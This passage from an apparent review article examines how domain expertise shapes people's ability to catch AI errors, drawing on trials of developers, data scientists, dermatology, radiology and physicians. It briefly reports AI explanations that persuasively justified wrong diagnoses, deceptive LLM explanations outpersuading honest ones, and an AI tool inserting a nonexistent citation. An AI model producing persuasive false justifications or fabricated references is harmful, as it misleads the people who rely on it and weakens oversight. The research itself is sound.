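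### When help costs experts time

None of these studies found a large loss among the most skilled, but a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did find one when it measured time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 software developers completed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

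Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with an uncertainty range from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. This helps explain why they used AI even though they were free not to. In the screen recordings that the researchers checked, developers used AI on more than four-fifths of the tasks where it was allowed.

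Several details resemble expertise reversal. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew better, and they reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how their projects worked. They accepted less than 44% of the code it generated, and most said they had to make major changes to it. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and waiting for it took another 4%. If a task would take two hours without AI, a 19% slowdown adds about 23 minutes. Over the whole task, the developer would spend about 13 minutes reviewing and cleaning up and 6 minutes waiting. Writing prompts also took time, but the AI reduced the time developers spent coding and searching for information.

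But the AI's unreliability probably also contributed to the slowdown, whereas the guidance in Kalyuga's experiments was correct. Becker and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to establish the causes of the slowdown. It also had no beginners, so it can't show whether the same tools would have sped up a newcomer to the project. The researchers do say their results are consistent with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others.

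The slowdown may not have lasted. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI, and the new ones took 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges include zero. These figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers declined to take part as they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

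METR considers the data too unreliable to estimate the true effect, but thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The developers had not become less expert, so the 2025 slowdown is evidence about experts using the tools available then, and a poor basis for predicting how experts will do with current tools.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much the user has to add to the AI's output. A support agent can often send a suggested reply to a customer unchanged. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East in which the Kenyan trial's researchers discuss their results, says that most earlier studies looked at narrow tasks like this, where even weak performers benefit because they can use AI output with little modification. The Kenyan owners, by contrast, had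 to pick a few suggestions out of two dozen, from an adviser that knew only what they had told it about their business.

The studies also define skill differently. The weaker half of the Boston Consulting Group sample would count as experts in most settings, and they ranked low only relative to very able colleagues. The claim that AI helps the less skilled most may hold within such a group but fail for people with no background in the field, as it did for the technologists who tried to write articles.

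Poor advice can cause delays or errors, depending on when people can stop working. METR's developers worked until their code was good enough to pass their projects' review, so bad suggestions slowed them down. The consultants given the misleading business case could submit whenever they were ready. Those with AI finished between 18% and 30% sooner and were wrong more often, which suggests that they saved some of that time by checking less. Paying overseers per item they judge would push them towards the same kind of error.

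Checking is also harder in some tasks than in others. An experienced agent can read a suggested reply in seconds. A developer has to work out how new code will behave in a million-line project. A shop owner may have to lower prices and wait to find out whether doing so raises profits.

A simple model shows how this cost can turn the same help into a gain for one person and a loss for another. Suppose a task takes someone *T* minutes alone. With AI, they spend *C* minutes on prompting, waiting and checking. A share *a* of the AI's outputs are usable, and when the output is unusable they do the task themselves. The average time with AI is then

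*C* + (1 − *a*) × *T*

and AI saves time only if *C* is less than *a* × *T*. Experts work faster, so their *T* is smaller and the condition is harder to meet. In the invented example below, prompting, waiting and checking take 20 minutes for everyone.

| | Expert | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 30 minutes | 120 minutes |
| With AI, if half its outputs are usable | 35 minutes | 80 minutes |
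| With AI, if 90% of its outputs are usable | 23 minutes | 32 minutes |

The weaker AI saves the newcomer 40 minutes but slows the expert down, even with no extra mental load on the expert. The better AI saves both of them time, much as METR's two trials would suggest. Experts may also check faster than newcomers. If the expert needed only 10 minutes to prompt, wait and check, even the weaker AI would save them 5 minutes.

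The table is based on the generous assumption that the newcomer can tell usable output from unusable output. A newcomer who can't may skip the check and accept whatever the AI produces. That takes only a few minutes, so it would look like the largest gain in a study that measures speed. But with the weaker AI, half of the accepted work would be wrong.

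## Why people without domain knowledge miss AI errors

People can read an AI's wrong answer carefully and still accept it, because they notice an error only if something looks wrong to them, and that depends on what they already know.

### What it takes to notice an error

Suppose an AI agent builds a model that uses records of employees' meetings and working hours to predict who will leave a company, and reports that the model's predictions are right more than 90% of the time. An experienced data scientist would probably doubt this figure, since people leave for reasons that don't show up in those records, such as a partner's new job. The data scientist expects the accuracy to fall roughly within a certain range, even without knowing the right figure.

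The data scientist also knows where projects like this usually go wrong. One common flaw is *label leakage*, in which a model's input reveals the answer it is supposed to predict. Someone who knows about leakage may check for it even when the accuracy seems plausible.

Suspecting an error helps little unless the overseer can test the suspicion. The data scientist can find the code that defines "leaving" and compare it with the list of variables the model uses. Someone who confirms an error still needs the confidence to overrule a result that looks finished, perhaps just before a deadline.

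A novice might think 90% is a sign of good work, have never heard of leakage, and be unable to read the code. They could ask the agent whether anything is wrong, but they would have to know what to ask and whether to believe the reply. Some errors take less knowledge to catch, such as the mismatched figures in the strawberry fact-check, which any attentive rater could spot.

A simple model shows how these abilities combine. Let *e* be the chance that a wrong answer clashes with the overseer's expectation, and *f* the chance that the overseer looks in the right place because such work often fails there. Either is enough to raise a suspicion. Let *t* be the chance that the overseer can then confirm the error, and *o* the chance that they go on to overrule the AI. If these chances are independent,

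catch rate = [1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)] × *t* × *o*

In an invented example, an expert with an *e* of 50%, an *f* of 60%, and a *t* and *o* of 90% each catches 65% of errors. A novice with values of 10%, 10%, 30% and 50%, in the same order, catches only 3%. Encouraging the novice to speak up, so that *o* rises to 90%, raises the catch rate to only 5%.

### A hidden flaw in a finished piece of work

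The example of the departing employees comes from *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 20 professionals at a large technology company attempted a task from its hiring process for data scientists. Five were data scientists, and the rest were software engineers, product managers and designers. The researchers classed eight participants as experts in data science and 12 as novices, based on participants' ratings of their own skills and experience. Everyone had 30 minutes and the same AI coding agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

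The data contained no record of who had left the company, as participants were told in the instructions, so they had to construct a substitute. In advance tests, the agent had defined its substitute with the same variables it then used to make predictions. For example, it might count people as leavers if they worked long hours and had few contacts, then "predict" departures from hours and contacts. Such a model only reproduces the agent's own rule, so its high accuracy is not evidence that it can predict who actually leaves.

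Fifteen of the 20 participants trained a model, and 11 of them produced one with this flaw without noticing it. The rate did not differ much between novices (seven of nine) and experts (four of six). Only two of the 20 participants recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were expert data scientists.

One novice, a designer, sent the agent two messages. He first pasted in the instructions and asked for a plan, then asked whether the result included everything the instructions required. His work scored 100% for completeness, but afterwards he couldn't explain how his model worked. His second message checked whether all the parts were there, but it couldn't show whether the model made sense. Another novice had AI agents criticise each other's work, which also produced a complete result that still contained the flaw.

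Distrust of AI did not make up for missing knowledge. The participant least comfortable delegating work to AI, also a designer, kept reading its output but said she "cannot really pick out issues". Her work scored 38% for validity, below the novices' average of 50%. Participants who trusted AI more felt more confident in their results, but graders did not rate those results any higher or lower.

Experts averaged 51% on questions testing their understanding of their own work, while novices averaged 22%. Four of seven experts could explain which variables their model used, compared with one of ten novices. Yet three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. One of them had given the work to several agents and ran out of time before he could review their output. Understanding the work also took time away from finishing it. Participants who understood their work well completed 30% of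 the task on average, while the others completed 76%.

Participants then reviewed another flawed analysis, this time without AI, of who had adopted a software tool. 70% objected that it left out everyone who had not adopted the tool, but nobody noticed that it reported correlations of −0.005, which is practically zero, next to text explaining what a negative correlation would mean. To spot this, they would have had to compare the number with the text and know that it was too small to matter.

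The study had only 20 participants, all from one company, so it can't establish how much expertise helps people catch errors, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses. The recordings are more useful for showing how people miss errors. The novices made some effort to check, but their checks could not have exposed this flaw.

### How an explanation can fill the gap

When novices use an AI's explanation to check its answer, they rely on the same system they are supposed to be checking. The explanation can seem to supply everything they lack, since it gives them an answer to expect, points to the features that matter, and appears to test the answer against those features. If it sounds certain, it may also discourage them from overruling the AI. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the result "epistemia", a condition in which plausible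 language replaces evaluation and people feel that they know something without having judged it.

Experiments suggest that people respond to features of an explanation that have little to do with its truth. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers even when the answers were no more accurate. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), deceptive explanations changed people's minds more often than honest ones did.

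*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) describes two experiments on how explanations affect skin diagnosis by people with different levels of medical knowledge. In the first, 623 people with no medical background had a short lesson on recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They judged each photograph both with and without an AI's verdict. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly 10 of the 12.

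They also randomly assigned participants to one of four forms of help. One group saw only the AI's verdict and a confidence score. Another saw a heat map of which parts of the photograph contributed most to the verdict. A third saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis, and a fourth read a short explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images.

On average, accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table gives the changes in percentage points for each form of help, and the AI accuracy needed to break even.

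| Form of help | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | Overall | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

Written explanations raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right, which was 10 times out of 12, and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong, for an overall gain of about 7.7 points. They helped most because the AI was usually right. If it had been right on only half the photographs, written explanations would have lowered accuracy by almost 4 points, and the AI's verdict alone by 3.

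The break-even points are almost the same because adding a written explanation to the AI's verdict increased the gain and the loss by similar factors, about 1.6 and 1.4. So people followed the AI more often but became hardly any better at telling when to follow it. Copying every verdict would have given them a higher score, 83.3%.

The evidence that written explanations differ from the other forms is modest, and the differences in overall accuracy between the four groups could be due to chance. There is clearer evidence that written explanations, compared with the bare verdict, widened the gap between what people gained from right verdicts and what they lost from wrong ones. Most of the overall improvement came from recognising harmless moles. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

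The written explanations were persuasive whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, partly because of how the researchers produced them. A separate model classified each photograph, and the researchers then gave its diagnosis to GPT-4V and asked for the reasons behind it. GPT-4V therefore argued for wrong diagnoses as readily as for right ones.

In one case, the classifier had mistaken an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma. The explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry was on the checklist that participants had just learned, so the explanation would have seemed correct to anyone who checked it against the photograph. But some harmless moles are also asymmetrical, and the participants lacked the experience to know when asymmetry is misleading.

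Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, poor written explanations raised lay people's accuracy more than poor heat maps or poorly chosen photographs did. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News article about the research, reports that people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This may be because a vague statement fits almost any mole, so the reader has little to contradict.

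When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. That makes errors harder to catch later, because an overseer who feels certain probably won't ask for a second opinion. Xu and colleagues caution that GPT-4V may have sounded more confident than usual because they told it to list only features it was certain of.

### Whether physicians resisted the AI's errors

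The second experiment involved 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience. Wrong AI advice changed their accuracy by no more than about 2 points with any form of help, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the physicians had relied on their own expertise. Zewe reports the lead author's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while a non-expert uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

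That explanation is plausible, but the physicians also had a much harder task. They looked at photographs of many different skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses, with 445 diseases available as suggestions. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 points, whereas the lay people started at about 70%. Because the physicians' own first diagnosis was usually wrong, it would also have been a poor standard for checking the AI.

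When the AI was wrong, the lay people who saw written explanations lost 21 points of accuracy, or roughly 30% of the answers they would otherwise have got right. Losing the same share would have lowered the physicians' accuracy by only about 3.5 points, which is too little for the experiment to detect reliably. Around 38 physicians received each form of help, and each saw two or three wrong AI verdicts, which makes about 95 judgements per group. Perhaps 11 of those would have been right without AI, so a 30% loss would be about three answers.

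The change in accuracy also can't show how often physicians adopted the AI's mistakes, so it would miss much of the harm. A physician could replace one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis without changing the score. In the lay task, there were only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to a wrong verdict gave up a right one.

The physicians also showed some sign of reluctance to follow the AI even when it was right. The AI was right on about 79% of the photographs, but with its help the physicians' first choice was right only 33% of the time. The correct disease was among their three choices about 60% of the time, so they often listed it without putting it first. Much of their apparent resistance to the AI's errors may have been a general reluctance to put its suggestion first, which protects against wrong advice but also loses the benefit of correct advice.

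Because the two tasks were not comparable, 320 medical students also did the physicians' task. The students relied more on the AI than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Since both groups did the same task, this result supports the view that clinical experience makes people less inclined to follow an AI. It is weaker evidence that experience makes them better at recognising its errors.

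The researchers counted people as deferring to the AI if they gave no right answers on photographs the AI had got wrong. After adjusting for other differences, the share who deferred was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. But people who know little can give no right answers without being influenced by the AI. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of getting two such photographs wrong, compared with 85% for someone who is right 8% of the time. A small difference in knowledge could therefore produce the whole gap between physicians and students.

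The same problem affects the finding that lay people who deferred to the AI were less accurate than the others when working without it (65.8% against 72.5%). The pattern may well be real, since people who know less have more reason to defer, but the measure itself partly produces it.

Physicians gained least from written explanations, which raised their accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 points for the AI's verdict alone, although the difference could be due to chance. Specialists may make better use of explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's verdicts alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Of these dermatologists, 34 did better with the explanations, but 20 did worse.

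### Whether it matters who answers first

Both experiments also varied when participants saw the AI's verdict. In the "human-first" half of the conditions, participants made a diagnosis, saw the verdict and could then change their answer. In the "AI-first" half, they saw the verdict along with the photograph, gave an answer, and then reconsidered it after the verdict had disappeared.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's verdict made almost no difference to people's final accuracy, though in principle it should help by giving them an expectation to compare with the verdict. Accuracy differed between the two orders by half a percentage point among lay people and 2 points among physicians, and neither difference was statistically significant.

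The share of lay people who were never right when the AI was wrong was about 8 percentage points higher in the AI-first conditions. Among physicians who saw written explanations, it was 19 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant once the researchers accounted for participants' other characteristics. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about the research, says the order mattered almost as much as who was making the judgement. The results don't support a claim that strong, but they don't rule out that the order affects people's willingness to defer to the AI.

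Novices also benefit less from answering before they see the AI's answer, because their own answers are less reliable. A novice who does little better than chance will often disagree with a good AI, and will be wrong in most of those cases. Deciding which disagreements to investigate takes domain knowledge the novice lacks.

### When the user decides what the AI sees

In the skin experiments, the AI and the participant looked at the same photograph. In a conversation, the user decides what to tell the AI and needs some knowledge to recognise which details matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,298 people in the UK.

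Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to say which conditions might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

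When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. People without a model were just as good at choosing the right action, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using one.

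The models lost some accuracy because users left things out. They mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their scores with the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the user's opening message was incomplete in 16. In seven of those, more symptoms came up later. A doctor knows which missing detail would change the diagnosis and would ask about it, but a patient may not realise it is worth mentioning.

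Participants also chose poorly among the suggestions they received. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists had an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. This was only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions, so the participants' own judgement added very little.

Most of these people did not over-rely on the AI, and they often ignored its correct suggestions. The models also gave inconsistent advice that only a knowledgeable user could have recognised as dangerous. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Nothing in the second conversation would have shown a layperson that the advice was wrong.

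Some users steered a conversation away from a model's mistake despite lacking medical training. All three models date from 2024. A newer one might ask better follow-up questions and recover some of the missing details, but the user would still have to decide which of its suggestions to believe.

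## Why trained professionals also accept wrong AI advice

Professionals often know enough to recognise an AI's mistake, but that helps only if they look for one. An expert who recognises 60% of the errors in the outputs they inspect will catch only 30% of all errors if they inspect half of the outputs. Professionals also defer to wrong advice they have inspected, sometimes when the evidence against it is in front of them.

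### How automation draws attention away

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka found that people using automated cockpit systems treated the systems' signals as a substitute for looking for information themselves. This can lead to an *error of omission*, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a pilot might overlook a fuel leak because no warning light came on. It can also lead to an *error of commission*, in which someone acts on a wrong signal, such as a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine after a false fire warning.

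In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both errors by where people direct their attention. They found that people become complacent when they have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Because attention is limited, it is sensible to neglect automation that usually works, until it fails. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

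Checking also finds errors less often as an AI improves. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches 60% of errors. If the AI is right 90% of the time, an expert needs about 17 checks, or almost an hour and a half, to find one error. If it is right 99% of the time, the expert needs about 167 checks, or 14 hours. A busy expert may reasonably check less, although a missed error could be serious. In an earlier review quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), Lyell and Coiera found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

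People also defer more to advice that is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) writes that a radiologist can check a suspicious spot marked by AI on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking an AI's diagnosis of a complicated patient takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests that this difference may be why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial he reviewed had tested the idea.

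Doctors make both kinds of error. In a study Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. On cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that software had misread. Clinicians accepted about a quarter of the incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

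The British result matters for any overseer who uses an AI to look for flaws, because a list of objections that omits the real flaw could make the overseer less likely to find it than if they had no list.

### Experience among radiologists

A 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is still one of the clearest tests of whether experience protects people from wrong AI advice. As Sánchez reports, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Next to each image, the researchers showed a category they had chosen themselves but attributed to a new AI. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

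*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar experiment. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on 20 brain scans, once with an AI's markings and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. The table shows how participants at each experience level did in the two experiments.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Scans rated clear, no AI | Same scans rated clear, false AI finding |
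|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the least experienced, but they still got more than half wrong. When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups did almost equally well, so testing them only on correct suggestions would have missed the value of experience.

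On the brain scans, false findings had no visible effect on the very experienced readers. Some of the false findings were harmless variations in anatomy, such as a small widening where one artery branches off another. A reader who has seen many of these can recognize the marked spot as harmless, while a beginner sees only an odd-looking spot that the AI has marked. But each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect on the most experienced readers.

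Training seems to matter early in a career too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that training level had a large protective effect (odds ratio 0.09). The residents judged written cases rather than images, and the researchers want larger studies to confirm the result.

This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experts are susceptible, since experts could still be less susceptible than novices. The size of the effect in the mammography study is harder to interpret, because 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The study also compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of the misread images the radiologists would have read correctly alone. Some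 of those errors may not be over-reliance in the strict sense.

### Physicians trained to evaluate AI advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial of 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had been taught about AI's failings in a 20-hour course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional medical resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o.

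Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest. Three physicians graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

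These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups of physicians did equally well on those, the group given flawed advice was right about 62% of the time on the three cases with errors, roughly 29 points below the group given good advice.

As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show that the course failed. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap between the groups was harm from bad advice. Part of the gap presumably came from good advice helping the physicians who received it.

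### Errors that were easy to see

A missed diagnosis may reflect a gap in the physician's knowledge. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ruled out that explanation by giving 1,339 Greek schoolteachers the information they needed to spot the mistake. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, for which the fair mark was 8, while others saw one with a single right answer, for which it was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI, then asked for the teacher's own mark.

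When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' marks were off from the fair mark by an average of 1.39 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.59 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22%. The label made no significant difference when the suggestion was too generous.

The label's effect was small compared with the error that remained in every group. Teachers corrected only about half of the 3-point error in the harsh mark, whether they thought a person or an AI had given it. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice impaired physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Much apparent automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, whatever its source.

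Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the AI's harsh marks stand because they thought the AI was competent. But teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The researchers also asked about ability only after the teachers had graded, so teachers may have adjusted their opinion of the source to fit what they had just done. Some teachers may have had their own reasons for departing from the list, since several said they consider illness or family circumstances when grading.

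In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts with university degrees and teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing, before seeing an AI's scores and reasons. They then said how far they agreed with each and could revise their own scores. The researchers had altered 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them about the alterations. They later excluded eight of the altered scores, leaving 26 planted errors that anyone who watched the video could verify without specialist knowledge.

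The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. Those rates give a sensitivity *d′* of about 1.1 and a criterion *c* of about 0.7, so the experts could partly tell wrong scores from right ones but were reluctant to object. They caught 55% of the scores that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two.

The experts seldom changed their own scores, whether the AI was right or wrong. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Only about 11 of the 312 ratings on planted errors moved towards the false score. Whether this counts as good oversight depends on which score gets used. If the expert's score is final, an unnoticed planted error does almost no damage, but if the AI's score stands unless someone objects, more than half of the planted errors get through.

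The experts also benefited from the AI. On scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment, although some of that improvement could come from rating the videos a second time. The AI also identified a mistake in a biology video, which placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts, who were experienced teachers but not necessarily biologists, had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

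### Whether familiarity with AI helps

People who know about AI's failings can still miss its errors, though that knowledge might make them more careful, whatever they know about the subject. Fortune (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz, who leads a Columbia University team that develops AI for healthcare, used an AI tool to polish a paper, and it inserted a reference to a source that did not exist. "I know about hallucinations," he said, but he learned of the false reference only when the journal asked about it.

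In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the wings and tail of a pictured aircraft whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers also combined each person's knowledge of AI, how much they had heard about it and whether they had used it into a measure of AI background.

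When given AI advice, people with the least background changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The curve shows how often people switched answers, whether or not switching was a mistake. The advice was right or wrong at random, so someone who changed fewer answers avoided some bad advice but also missed some good advice. People averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they had little knowledge of their own to rely on. The top of the curve is also based on few people, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

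Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. After adjusting for differences such as AI background, they estimated that on easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8% of the time and the others 18%. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while this description made little difference to the others.

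West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and they scored higher than the comparison group on every measure of AI background. They were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%. But neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice. Something else distinguished the cadets, possibly military training, motivation or the three years between the surveys.

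Familiarity with AI may even make people overconfident. Fernandes and colleagues (2025) gave people logic problems from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In the first study, with 246 people, those using AI scored about 3 points above the norm but overestimated their scores by about 4 points (summarised in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, 2026). The researchers also found that people who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. People who overrate their results have less reason to check them, though this finding does not show that they accepted more wrong answers.

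The AI label made it harder for the Greek teachers who rated their technological skills highly to correct harsh marks, and had no clear effect on the others. This contrast is only suggestive because the uncertainty ranges for some of these groups overlap. Teaching people about AI has also had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that lessons improved how students used a language model for a science task, but a 2025 study of a short AI literacy course found no reduction in over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

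An overseer who knows only that AI makes mistakes has a reason to check its answers, but can't tell from that which ones are wrong. Knowing where a particular system tends to fail might help more, but none of these studies tested that.

### When expertise protects

Whether experts should resist an AI depends on how accurate they are compared with it. Suppose an overseer would be right with probability *q* on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the chance that the overseer is right is

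*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

The overseer is right in more than half of disagreements with the AI only if the overseer's accuracy, *q*, is greater than the AI's, *p*. Against an AI that is right 90% of the time, an expert who is right 85% of the time is right in 39% of disagreements, and a novice who is right 60% of the time is right in 14%. An expert who is right 95% of the time is right in 68%. So an expert slightly less accurate than the AI would do best, on average, to defer to it, and would then accept some wrong advice.

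However, the expert who is right 85% of the time on average may be almost certain about a familiar case and close to guessing on an unusual one. If they can tell which cases are familiar, they can improve on the AI by keeping their own answer on those when it disagrees. The very experienced readers of brain scans may have been able to do this when the AI marked a normal variation. The primary care physicians who seemed to resist wrong skin diagnoses were not in that position, because their own first diagnosis was usually wrong.

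Professionals who resist AI advice can do worse than lay people if they are no more accurate on their own. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Without the AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the lay people 71.4%, no real difference. When the AI showed only its verdict, the tutors answered wrongly on 66% of the items the AI got wrong, compared with 75.5% for the lay people. But the tutors also answered wrongly on 20.6% of the items the AI got right, compared with 13.4% for the lay people. Across all the forms of help, the tutors averaged about 72% and the lay people about 75%. The tutors' scepticism protected them from some bad advice but also led them to reject good advice, which was more common.

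Radiologists can also accept wrong AI advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. If both are based on the same image, a misleading shadow can make both wrong, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems.

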